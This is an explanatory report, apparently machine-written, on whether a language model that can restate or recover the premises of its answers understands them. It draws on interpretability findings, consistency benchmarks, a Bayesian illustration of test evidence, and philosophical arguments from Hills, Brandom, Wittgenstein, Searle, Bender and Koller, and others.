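# Does a language model that can reproduce the premises of its own answer understand it?

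## What it means for a model to reproduce the premises of its answer

A large language model is a computer program that, after training on a very large body of text, continues whatever text it receives. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. If a user asks for the reasons behind an answer, these assistants nearly always give some. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether those reasons come from a grasp of the subject or only from familiarity with how people word claims and the reasons for them.

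Suppose a model states that a paperclip is made of metal. When a user asks why, the model replies that a paperclip is made of steel and that steel is a metal. *Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022), which describes a question-answering system of the same name, gives this example. The two supporting statements are premises. A premise is a statement from which an answer is meant to follow, alone or with others. Here the answer does follow, because nobody can accept both premises and consistently deny that a paperclip is made of metal. In this report, premise reproduction means that a model states, restates or recovers the premises of an answer it has given.

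A model can reproduce the premises of its answer in four ways. In *repeating*, the conversation already says of a paperclip that "it is made of steel, and steel is a metal", and the model gives these reasons again when the user asks for them. In *producing the premises in a fresh context*, someone asks the model what a paperclip is made of and why, in a new query where it can't see its earlier answer or reasons. *Restating* means giving the same premises in other words, for instance that the wire in a paperclip is steel and that steel belongs among the metals. In *recovering*, an experimenter hides one of the premises and asks the model to supply it.

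How hard it is to recover a missing premise depends on what text the model is still given. If the text still includes "steel is a metal", the model only has to connect "paperclip" to "steel", and both words are in the text. If the experimenter removes that premise too, the original reason can't be determined from the answer alone, because a paperclip made of iron or aluminium would also be metal.

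### What a model can do by copying

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every token that might come next, given the text so far, which is called its context. The program picks one, adds it to the context and runs the model again. So the model draws on two things, the context and its weights, which are the numerical settings fixed in training. Most current models use a design called the transformer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describes two kinds of component in the transformer with roughly separate roles. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and multilayer perceptrons often retrieve facts stored in the weights.

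A model can repeat text from its context using little more than its attention heads. Some of these, known as induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever came after it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives the example of the text "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", where the head finds the earlier "cat" and makes "sat" more likely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defined these heads by their behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens, which have no meaning to understand. A model could therefore repeat "steel is a metal" by the same mechanism it would use to repeat gibberish, so the repetition alone doesn't show whether it understands the sentence.

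A model can paraphrase a premise through a kind of copying, though not by copying token by token, so a paraphrase is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes a further set of attention heads that copy whole words and names as units. Models depend on these heads to find synonyms and translate single words. When the researchers disabled 32 of the heads that copy token by token in Llama-2-7b and prompted it to copy a sentence exactly, it paraphrased the sentence instead. Llama-3-8b, with its token-copying heads similarly disabled, rewrote a Python loop in a more compact form. A model can thus reword a premise in its prompt without working anything out about paperclips. Still, these heads carry over something closer to a word's meaning than to its spelling, which is more than one would expect of a system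 that only shuffles strings. The experiments covered four open models of roughly seven or eight billion parameters (the individual weights) and no large commercial model. The results were less clear for one of the four, Pythia-6.9b.

A model can't copy from the conversation in a fresh context, and some evidence suggests that this matters in practice. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili et al., 2023) studied factual errors, not reasons, in Llama 65B, which is now an old model. The model listed, for example, politicians born in a given city, then wrote and answered questions to check its list. Without checking, 17% of the names were correct. This rose to 29% when the model answered the checking questions with the draft in view, and to 36% when it answered them in a separate prompt without the draft. The test had only 56 questions, so the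 exact figures deserve little weight, but the team also observed directly that models tended to repeat their own false statements when these were in the context.

A more recent experiment suggests that visible text influences a model's answer but does not fully determine it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked Gemma 3 12B two-choice questions about the latitude of cities and then let it revise its answers, often after giving it advice that they attributed to another model. The model changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer, and in 32.5% when the experimenters had hidden it. Copying alone does not explain this well, because in a control task about which of two numbers was even, the model abandoned a wrong answer 74.5% of the time when the experimenters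 displayed it as the model's own.

A model keeps the same weights even in a fresh context. "Steel is a metal" may have appeared many times in its training data, and the model may repeat it by rote, as a child can recite that the mitochondrion is the powerhouse of the cell.

### Surface regularity and understanding

The suspicion is that a model may only be following surface regularities, which are patterns in wording, or in which sentences go together, that a system can follow without representing what the sentences are about. The simplest are word counts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of how often "dog", rather than "cat", follows "The best pet is a". Other regularities connect whole sentences. For example, people often support "an X is made of metal" with "an X is made of steel" and "steel is a metal". A system that had learned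 only this template could correctly explain why paperclips and saucepans are made of metal, but it would give the same explanation for wooden spoons.

Tafjord and colleagues saw something similar in an early version of their system. Given the false claim that a rabbit has six legs, it supplied the premises that a rabbit is an animal and that animals have six legs. The conclusion follows from these premises, but the second is false. The system had been trained only on good examples, and the team had not yet added the step in which it checks whether its premises are true. The case illustrates that a system can produce an explanation with the right form but the wrong content. It does not establish that the system had no usable information about rabbits.

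*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) observes that the word "understanding" has no agreed rigorous definition, and a definition that settled the dispute in advance would be useless here. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) start from a commonsense idea, common among philosophers, that to understand something is to see how things are connected. On a minimal working definition based on this idea, a system understands an answer only if what it does with the answer depends on how the things in question are connected, and not just on the wording.

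Someone who understands that a paperclip is made of metal can work out that a magnet would not pick it up if it were plastic, and that spelling it "paper clip" in the question would not change the answer. The philosopher James Woodward, whom Chen and colleagues cite, holds that "seeing" or "grasping" connections is the ability to answer what-if questions of this kind. People who disagree about language models can all accept this working sense of understanding as necessary, and still disagree about what else understanding requires and how anyone could tell that a system has reached even this much. Philosophers are divided on whether understanding also requires conscious experience.

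### Three kinds of consistency

Many tests in this area check whether several answers agree, and researchers use the word "consistency" for quite different kinds of agreement.

*Self-consistency* is agreement among several answers sampled from a model on the same prompt. The answers can differ because the program usually picks tokens partly at random. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced a method that samples many lines of reasoning and takes the most common final answer. The method improved results on all four models in that study. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) builds the same preference into the sampling itself, favouring answers that many plausible lines of reasoning support. In the paperclip case, one would ask the same question twenty times and count how often the model answered "metal".

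*Paraphrase consistency* is giving the same answer to differently worded questions with the same meaning. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) uses the pair "Seinfeld originally aired on" and "Seinfeld premiered on". A model that completes one with NBC and the other with ABC is inconsistent, while a model that completes both with ABC is consistent but wrong. Accuracy on one wording doesn't guarantee consistency either. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026), GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but was consistent across logically equivalent versions in only 60.3% of cases.

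*Logical consistency* holds among different claims. A model violates it if it affirms that a paperclip is steel and that steel is a metal, but denies that a paperclip is metal. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested claims of this form, such as "a golden retriever is a dog, every dog is a mammal, so a golden retriever is a mammal". They counted how often the probabilities that models assigned to each statement respected the rule better than chance. The smallest Gemma 3 model's did so on 81.0% of examples, and the 12-billion-parameter version's on only 40.4%. The team warns against concluding that larger models reason worse, because the larger ones tended to give the specific statement (dog) a higher probability than the broad one (mammal), which the measure penalises. All the models were pre-trained models with at most 14 billion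 parameters, so the result is weak evidence about today's leading assistants.

These labels vary across the literature. *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (2023) uses "self-consistency" for a kind of logical consistency. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024) uses it to mean that a model gives matching answers to a question and to its own translation of that question, which is paraphrase consistency where the model writes the paraphrase.

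### How much a pass proves

Chen and colleagues imagine two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One, LOOK-UP, stores a table of measurements. The other, EQUATION, uses Newton's laws to compute the distance as half the acceleration due to gravity times the square of the time. On one assessment, LOOK-UP scores 83% and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. Both systems can answer a question about a time that appears in the table, so a correct answer does little to show which one produced it. Only EQUATION can answer when the time is missing from the table.

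Tests of premise reproduction work the same way. How strongly a pass supports the claim that a system understands depends on how often a system that understands would pass and how often one that merely follows surface regularities would. The figures below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

Take 200 systems, of which 100 understand their answers and 100 only follow patterns. Someone draws one at random, so the odds start even. Suppose that understanding systems pass the test at a rate of 0.9 and pattern-following ones at a rate of 0.6. Then 90 of the first hundred pass and 60 of the second, and the chance that a system which passed is one that understands is 90 out of 150. In general, with *p* for the starting probability of understanding, *u* for the pass rate of understanding systems and *s* for that of pattern-following systems:

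probability of understanding after a pass = *pu* / (*pu* + (1 − *p*)*s*)

With *p* = 0.5, *u* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.6, the probability rises only from 0.5 to 0.6. If pattern-following systems passed at a rate of only 0.05, the same model's correct performance would raise it to 90/95, or about 0.95.

Failing the easier test is stronger evidence than passing it. Ten of the systems that understand fail it, as do 40 of those that don't, so a failure lowers the probability of understanding from 0.5 to 10/50, or 0.2. This result requires that systems that understand seldom fail for irrelevant reasons, such as misreading an instruction. If only 70% of them passed, a failure would lower the probability only to about 0.43.

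The result also depends on the starting probability. Somebody who begins with a probability of 0.1 that the model understands ends at about 0.14 after it passes the easier test, and at about 0.67 after it passes the harder one. Several easy passes add up only if they are independent of each other, in which case five would raise an even chance to about 0.88. But a model that uses the steel template to pass the paperclip question will pass the saucepan question the same way, so the second pass adds almost no evidence. Optimists and sceptics can therefore watch a model pass any number of such tests and still disagree almost as much as before.

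Richardson and colleagues quantify a related point. The three statements in the paperclip inference can be true or false in eight combinations, and only the combination with two true premises and a false conclusion breaks the rule. A system that assigned truth and falsehood by tossing a coin would therefore satisfy the rule seven times in eight. They measure how informative such a rule is in bits, and this one has about 0.19 bits, compared with one bit for a rule that a coin-tosser satisfies half the time.

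Nobody knows the pass rates for real models, and the rate for pattern-following systems is especially hard to estimate because it depends on which patterns they learned in training. It is fairly clear, though, that systems that understand their answers and systems that only follow patterns would both almost always succeed in repeating premises that are still in the context, so success at that is very weak evidence of understanding. Asking a model to produce the premises in a fresh context, or to recover a hidden one, can better distinguish the two, provided the model could not have memorized the material.

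### Three positions

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still deeply divided over whether models understand what they read and write. On one view, giving reasons for a claim is part of understanding it, so reproducing the premises counts directly towards understanding. On a second view, a system that has learned from text alone can produce consistent text, including reasons, without attaching any meaning to it, because nothing connects its words to the things they are about. On a third view, understanding depends on the internal process that produced the answer and the reasons, so two systems with identical outputs may differ in whether they understand.

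## The view that giving reasons is part of understanding

A child learns from a firefighter that faulty wiring caused the fire in her house. She now knows why the house burned, but most philosophers would hesitate to say that she understands why. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, uses this stock case to distinguish knowing why from understanding why. The child can't explain how faulty wiring starts a fire, and she probably can't say whether the same thing could happen at her school or what would have prevented it. If she could do these things, it would be hard to name anything she still lacked.

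A similar argument applies to simple statements. Imagine a man who insists that a paperclip is made of metal but is equally happy to say that it is wood all the way through. He can't name anything that would support his claim, and he draws no conclusions from it. His listeners would doubt that he means what they mean by "metal", not just that he knows much about paperclips. So understanding a claim seems to require some grasp of what supports it and what follows from it, though it may require other things too.

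Understanding comes in degrees, which Wei's logic ranks by the standard of explanation a person meets. At the lowest level, she has some explanation of a fact. At the next, which Wei intends to capture everyday understanding, she can also explain why that explanation works. For example, she can say that the wiring caused the fire because a damaged wire heats up when current passes through it. This ranking suits language models poorly. Their training text contains many accounts of how electrical fires start, so a model may produce the deeper explanation as easily as the shallow one. We therefore learn much less from asking a model a follow-up "why?" than from asking the child.

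### Hills's six abilities

In *Understanding Why* (2015), the philosopher Alison Hills describes what people like the child lack. On her account, someone who understands why something is true has a correct belief about the reason and has the connection between reason and conclusion under her control. In favourable circumstances, she can do six things.

| Ability | In the paperclip case | Does premise reproduction test it? |
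|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | See why "it's steel" settles the matter | No |
| Give the explanation in her own words | Say that the wire is steel and that steel belongs among the metals | Yes, when a model restates its premises |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | Told only that the object is steel, conclude that it is metal | No, because the model has already given the answer |
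| Supply the reason for the conclusion | Told that a paperclip is metal, explain that it is steel | Yes, in a fresh context or with a premise hidden |
| Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason | Told that a drawing pin is brass, conclude that it is metal | No |
| Supply a similar reason for a similar conclusion | Told that a drawing pin is metal, explain that it is brass | No |

Premise reproduction covers two of the six, and in both the model starts from an answer it already has. A model that had stored "a paperclip is metal because it is steel" as a single string could pass by repeating it. It would struggle only if a tester started from the reason or asked about a different object.

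With language models, the usefulness of this test depends heavily on how different the new object is. A model that only follows the steel template would still answer correctly about a steel saucepan, but it would go wrong on a wooden spoon.

Her account also requires correct beliefs, which rules out the system that said a rabbit has six legs because animals have six legs. Whether any current AI system has beliefs is controversial. Chen and colleagues suggest that accounts of this kind could require other internal representations instead of beliefs, provided these have the same explanatory content.

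They also distinguish between the view that understanding consists in good performance and the view that good performance is only evidence of something inside the system, which helps in interpreting test results. Hills is closer to the first view, since she thinks much of understanding is a set of abilities. She also allows that someone might acquire understanding through luck, so being trained only on text would not by itself disqualify a model. But one good answer is still only evidence of an ability, so the earlier calculation of how much a pass proves applies here too.

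### Brandom's parrot

Hills writes about understanding why something is so. In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, the philosopher Robert Brandom makes a broader claim about what it takes to grasp any statement. His position, inferentialism, is that a statement's content comes from its role in reasoning.

Brandom asks what separates a parrot that has learned to say "That's red" in front of red things from a person who says the same. Both respond reliably, but so does a thermostat that turns on the furnace at 60 degrees, and in a sense so does a lump of iron, which rusts in some surroundings and not in others. Brandom finds it easy but uninformative to say that the person is aware of what she is saying. His answer, which he takes from Wilfrid Sellars, is that she can reason with the sentence. She concludes that the thing is red if someone tells her it is scarlet. From its being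 red, she concludes that it is coloured, and she won't also agree that it is green. The parrot does none of this. It follows that nobody could have the concept *red* without having other concepts.

The reasoning here need not be formal logic. In one of Brandom's examples, someone hears that Pittsburgh is west of Princeton and concludes that Princeton is east of Pittsburgh. The step is good because of what "west" and "east" mean. Sellars called such steps material inferences. Another is "It's steel, so it's metal". Sellars and Brandom think this step is good without the added premise "steel is a metal", and that mastering the step is part of knowing what steel is. Many philosophers would say instead that the premise is hidden in the argument, which is incomplete until someone adds it.

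If they are right, being able to state a premise is different from mastering the inference. A plumber might always correctly identify which pipes are metal, yet be unable to explain why when a customer asks. A model might produce the sentence "steel is a metal" on request without ever having relied on it. On Brandom's view, the plumber is closer to understanding than the model is.

Brandom also quotes Sellars's list of possible attitudes to material inference. The last and most dismissive is that these trains of thought are mere associations, "concealing their intellectual nudity with stolen 'therefores'". Sellars rejected this as an account of human thinking, but sceptics now believe something close to it about language models. An inferentialist ought to be able to explain how an association differs from an inference.

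One difference between inference and co-occurrence is that inference has a direction. "Steel" and "metal" appear together in text, but we can infer only that something steel is metal, since plenty of metal things aren't steel. Another difference is that inference can rule things out. "Steel" and "brass" also appear together, often in the same list, yet a clip made entirely of one can't be made entirely of the other. A system that relied only on which words appear together would have trouble with both kinds of inference.

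Inferentialism also provides a test of whether a restatement keeps the original's content. Under this test, which Brandom finds in the early work of the logician Gottlob Frege, two sentences have the same content if swapping one for the other never turns a good inference into a bad one. Suppose a model restates "the paperclip is steel" as "the paperclip is a metal object". The answer that the paperclip is metal still follows, but "a magnet will pick it up" does not, though it followed from the original given what people know about steel. A tester who checked only whether the original answer still followed would not notice the difference.

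### Weak, strong and hyper-inferentialism

The parrot can make reports but can't reason from them. A model trained on text alone has the opposite problem, since it may handle "if it's scarlet, it's red" well but has never perceived anything red. Whether that disqualifies it from understanding depends on which version of inferentialism is true. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, return to three versions that Brandom distinguished in *Making It Explicit* (1994).

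- **Weak inferentialism** is the thesis that a role in inference is necessary for a statement to have conceptual content. Other things may be necessary too.
- **Strong inferentialism** adds that such a role is sufficient, if one counts as part of it the perceptions that entitle someone to apply a word and the actions that applying it leads to. Brandom adopts this version, on the usual reading.
- **Hyper-inferentialism** is the thesis that inferences from sentences to other sentences are sufficient, without perception or action.

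A text-only model can satisfy the weak thesis, but that shows only that it meets one requirement. Arai and Tsugawa think that such a model may fit hyper-inferentialism but can't fit the strong version, which counts the use of "red" by someone looking at something as part of the word's role. They add that models that take in both images and text could fit the strong version. Many of the leading assistants now take in both. But image input only makes it possible to fit the strong version. A model that labels a photograph "red" and then reasons as if the object might be green all over understands "red" no better than the parrot does.

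Most philosophers think hyper-inferentialism is hopeless because it seems to leave the word "red" unconnected to seeing. Its defenders reply that inferences can provide the connection. For example, from "the ball is in front of her", "the ball is red" and "the light is good", one may conclude that she sees that the ball is red. A text-only model could learn to make that inference, but it still couldn't pick the red ball out of a box. People who find this damning usually do so because they think meaning requires reference to the world.

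Under strong inferentialism, some words are harder for a language model to understand than others. Brandom allows that some concepts are used only in inference, not in reporting observations. A model could therefore grasp "prime number" fully even if its grasp of "scarlet" is bound to be incomplete.

### Repetition and mastery

In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to continue a series of numbers by adding two. He gets his exercises right, but they all stop at 1,000. When the teacher asks him to go on, he writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012, and thinks he is doing the same as before. His earlier answers fit both "add two" and "add two up to 1,000 and four after that", so the teacher could not have found out which rule he had learned by going over those exercises again.

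Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, concludes from these passages that producing outputs that conform to a pattern is different from following a rule. In practice, this means a teacher should set problems beyond the ones the pupil has drilled. This is hard to do with a language model because its training text is enormous and outsiders rarely know what was in it. A question that looks new to the tester may fall well within the range the model was trained on.

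Fenoglio also draws a stronger conclusion, using Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein. The correct next number is 1,002 because people have a practice of adding, in which they check and correct one another, and not because of anything about the pupil alone. If so, more and better exercises would not be enough to show that a system follows a rule, because the system would also have to take part in the practice.

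### Can a model commit itself to a claim?

Brandom ties understanding to the practice of giving reasons. In *Articulating Reasons*, he describes asserting something as undertaking a commitment. The speaker authorises other people to use her claim as a premise, and she takes responsibility for showing, if challenged, that she is entitled to it. People certainly use what chatbots tell them as premises, but it is much less clear that a chatbot takes responsibility for anything.

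Fenoglio argues that a language model that can reproduce the premises of its answer does not understand it, and that greater capability would make no difference. People, not the model, decide whether an output is correct and bear the consequences when somebody acts on it. An output that nobody reads has no standing. Undertaking a commitment means holding a position in a practice where others can challenge the speaker, penalise her and withdraw her entitlement to a claim. On this view, no behaviour could show that a model holds such a position, so even reproducing its premises flawlessly would bring it no closer to holding one. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position.

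Arai and Tsugawa view the models more favorably. They point out that nobody programs a language model with rules of logic. It learns from how people use the words to infer "it's a fruit" from "it's an apple", without a general premise in between, which is how Sellars thought material inference worked.

This also exposes them to an old objection by Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore. Someone might regularly infer from "that's a brown cow" that the animal is dangerous, but danger is surely not part of what "brown cow" means. Arai and Tsugawa reply that models learn "bachelors are unmarried" and "brown cows are dangerous" in the same way, and that W. V. Quine gave good reasons to doubt that anyone can separate truths of meaning from truths of fact. The reply is fair as a description of models, but an inferentialist who counts every transition a model has learned as part of meaning has nothing left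 to say about the stolen "therefores".

Their case for treating models as participants rests on training with human feedback. Raters compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to score the preferred response higher. Training reduces this quantity:

loss = −ln σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected))

Here *r* is the score and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is about 0.69 when the two responses have equal scores, and about 0.13 when the preferred one scores two points higher. Developers then adjust the language model so that its responses get high scores. Arai and Tsugawa regard a poor rating as a sanction in Brandom's sense, and so as part of a practice in which claims can be correct or incorrect.

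Training on raters' preferences is only loosely like losing an argument. Someone who loses an argument usually finds out which of her claims she has to give up. The preference formula records only which response a rater liked better. The rater may have objected to the tone, and even one who noticed a false premise can't mark it as the claim to withdraw.

Brandom has the more general worry that explaining norms by what speakers are disposed to do loses the difference between what they do and what they ought to do. Arai and Tsugawa answer that a practice consists of norms for those inside it and looks like a set of dispositions from outside. They may be right, but this helps only if the model is inside the practice, which Fenoglio denies. Arai and Tsugawa also leave open whether models count as rational users of concepts. Their paper makes a reasonable case that inferentialism describes how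 models handle words, and a much weaker one that models are answerable for what they assert.

Another difficulty for Fenoglio's argument is that someone can be answerable for a claim without understanding it. If a woman signs a contract written in a language she can't read, it binds her even though she understands none of it. If a court one day held a model liable for its advice, the model would become answerable for that advice without getting any better at reasoning about paperclips. Fenoglio could reply that the woman takes full part in other conversations, so her case doesn't show that understanding could exist outside any practice of giving reasons. Still, we can't tell whether she understands this contract from the fact that it binds her. To find out whether a model understands a particular claim, we have to look at what it can do with the claim.

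### Changing a premise

Brandom says that to grasp a concept is to know what else applying it commits one to, what entitles one to apply it, and what rules out applying it. On this view, asking a model to repeat its reasons is a poor test of its understanding. A tester can check all three kinds of knowledge by changing a premise the model has stated.

Suppose she asks, in a fresh context, whether a paperclip is metal and whether a magnet will pick it up. The model answers yes to both, because paperclips are steel, steel is a metal and magnets attract it. "Now suppose this one is solid brass," she says. The model should change its answer about the magnet, since magnets don't noticeably attract brass, but still say that the clip is metal. If she then supposes that the clip is solid plastic, both answers should be no. If she supposes that it is steel but painted red, both answers should be yes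 again.

The brass clip is the most informative, because only one of its two answers should change. A model that always gave its original answers would get both questions right only for the plain steel clip and the painted one. A model that switched both answers to "no" whenever the tester altered anything would get both right only for the plain steel clip and the plastic one. A model that answered by coin toss would get all eight answers right about once in 256 attempts.

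She can also test the inference in reverse. If she tells the model only that another clip is metal, it should not conclude that the clip is steel. If she tells the model that a clip is solid brass and that a magnet lifts the clip, it should respond that the two claims conflict, and might suggest that the clip is actually brass-plated steel.

These facts about brass and magnets appear in ordinary text, and a model may have memorised each of them. To avoid this, the tester can invent a material. She might say that the clip is made of velk, a metal that magnets don't attract, and later say that magnets do attract velk. The model then has to work from the premise she has supplied. It might still get through such a short chain of reasoning by filling in a template, and researchers have found models that state a concept correctly and then fail to apply it.

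The test can also cover something like answerability, though Fenoglio would not accept the result as evidence of a real commitment. Suppose a model advises a user to collect spilled paperclips from a carpet with a magnet. If the user reports that the clips are brass, the model should withdraw both the advice and the claim that supported it. If the user only says "I don't think so", it should withdraw neither. A model that backs down in both cases is reacting to the disagreement, whatever reasons it gives.

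## The view that consistent text can still lack meaning

Suppose a model passes every version of the paperclip test, including the clips of brass, plastic and invented metal. It states its premises whenever asked and drops them when it should. Many philosophers and linguists would still deny that it knows what its sentences are about. They would say it has only related words to other words. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey in which only about half of the language-processing researchers who replied agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

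### The Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, John Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but rules in English tell him which characters to hand out in response to which others. He identifies the characters only by their shapes. The people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions about it, and the characters he hands back answers, but he doesn't know this. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories just as well, but he knows what those stories are about. Searle concludes that running a program can't be sufficient for understanding, since he runs the Chinese program and understands none of the Chinese.

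Searle's target was a program that answered questions about stories like this one: a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Did he eat it? The story doesn't say, but clearly he didn't. If someone outside the room asked, in Chinese, for the reasons behind this answer, a good enough set of rules would cover that question too. Searle would copy out characters meaning that the hamburger was burned and that people who storm out without paying usually haven't eaten. He could restate these premises in different characters, or produce them again a year later without seeing his earlier reply, and still not know that the story involved food.

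If someone passed him a note in English asking why he wrote those characters, he would say he was following rules to write these shapes after those ones, rather than give any reason to do with hamburgers.

Some critics reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. The critics can say that his head now contains two systems, one with reasons about hamburgers and one with reasons about shapes. Searle objects that the Chinese system knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But that is how the Chinese system looks to the English speaker, and the critics think there is more to it. Asking for more reasons in Chinese wouldn't settle the dispute, because both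 sides already expect good ones.

He also does not think a body would help. If the program controlled a robot with a camera, the camera would only send him more symbols. He holds that understanding requires the causal powers of a brain, or equivalent ones, and he regards what else might have them as an empirical question.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, reach a similar conclusion from the way language models learn. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, that is, what people use the expressions to get across. If *E* is the set of expressions and *I* the set of intents, the meaning relation *M* is a set of pairs:

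*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines understanding an expression as working out what the speaker intended to communicate by it. A model trained only on text sees a vast number of expressions but none of the intents behind them, so the paper argues that the model has nothing from which to learn how the two are connected.

"Climbing towards NLU" illustrates this view with two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A describes a catapult she has invented for throwing coconuts, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!",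 as B often did to similar messages. But when a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus has no useful advice.

Suppose A also asks whether to load the catapult with coconuts or mangoes, and why. The octopus recommends coconuts and explains that they are hard and that hard things do more damage. It is adapting something B once said about stones. A month later it gives her the same explanation. If she asks for it in other words, the octopus replaces "hard" with "tough", which appears in similar messages. If she leaves a blank where the reason should go, it fills in the reason. But if a coconut and a mango sank to the seabed beside it, the octopus couldn't tell which one it had recommended.

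Bender and Koller also predict that a system trained only on text would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, because people constantly find new things to talk about. They gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a model from 2019, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's assistants would do much better. This counts against the prediction but doesn't refute the main argument, because these assistants also learn from human ratings and, in many cases, images. Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller accept that a system might learn some meaning from data that connects text to something else, so they think adding a camera could help.

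### Reasons in the training data

The octopus picked up its reasons from B. Language models have far more to learn from, because people often write claims with their reasons in textbooks, court judgments, model exam answers and online arguments. Training rewards a model for assigning a high probability to the text that comes next. If a model gives a probability of 0.01 to the reason that follows a claim, its loss on that reason is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. Raising the probability to 0.5 reduces the loss to about 0.7. Training therefore pushes the model to learn which reasons accompany which claims, regardless of what else it learns about paperclips.

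A model that learns to predict text also has to learn bad reasons. Many people have written that summer is hot because the Earth is closer to the Sun, so a good predictor has to learn that this reason goes with that claim. A system that only follows patterns is therefore more likely to pass a test of whether it can reproduce its premises, which makes passing weaker evidence of understanding.

Bender and Koller cite a 2019 example of how this can go wrong. In one test, a system reads a claim and a reason and chooses which of two further statements connects them. BERT, an early language model, did surprisingly well. Researchers then added negated versions of the items, so that particular words no longer correlated with the correct choice, and BERT's accuracy fell to chance. We can infer little about current models from this result, because they are far more capable.

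The argument shows only that a model could learn to give reasons by following surface regularities. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) points out that most models can memorise only a small fraction of their training text. They have to guess the rest, and he thinks guessing well requires some grasp of how the contents of sentences relate.

A model can learn from word counts that "morning" often follows "Good". But Lupyan et al. (2026) argue in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* that to predict recipes, scientific findings and descriptions of feelings, a sufficiently powerful system ends up learning a compressed model of the world that people were writing about. Language makes this easier because its vocabulary already contains useful abstractions. Almost everyone can learn number words, for example, though hardly anyone could invent them. They say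 the most direct test of whether language is special would be to compare networks trained on it with networks trained only on other data. They predict that the networks trained without language would struggle with analogies and other characteristically human kinds of thinking, but they don't report such a comparison.

This view depends on how much of the world can be reconstructed from text. Bender and Koller describe the messages on the cable as a projection of what A and B intended, and they think it hopeless to recover the intentions from the messages alone. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, also call text a projection, but they note that researchers can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a many-dimensional system from a one-dimensional record of it. They cite a study in which a text-only model recovered much of the structure of colour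 space, and another in which models matched their own structure to the real one after a few examples. If text preserves this much structure, the octopus might need only a few encounters with coconuts to connect the word to the object, so "hopeless" looks too strong.

### Meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill also object that Bender and Koller merely assume that meaning depends on reference. "Justice" is meaningful although nobody can point to justice, and "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although none can exist. Even for ordinary objects, reference may matter less than it seems. A country could make its postage stamps out of glass, and intelligent ants might use pheromones. We would still recognise these as stamps, because someone pays for them and attaches them to letters to have the letters delivered. On this view, which is closely related to Brandom's inferentialism, a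 word gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts, such as payment and delivery. The octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", just as people lacked part of the meaning of "water" before they knew its chemical composition.

This is more convincing for some words than for others, as with "prime number" and "scarlet". For example, it is more plausible for "stamps" than for "steel".

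Piantadosi and Hill add that the right relations among concepts allow one to determine what a word refers to. A thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam suggests otherwise. Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that its rivers contain XYZ, a different liquid that looks and behaves like water. Before chemistry, people on both planets would have written the same sentences and drawn the same inferences, but "water" would have referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on the other planet. A model trained on one planet's old books would be no different from a model trained on the other's.

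### Reference through other people

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use examples to argue that a word's history largely determines what it refers to. They imagine Luke, a logic student who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which credits him with proving that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts this to a friend. The claim is false, because Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it wouldn't be about anyone. Luke's word refers to Peano because he picked it up from people whose use of the name goes back to Peano. A language model learns the name from the same people, so its word may refer to him too. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved this, and they leave open whether the model itself, as opposed to its words, refers to anything.

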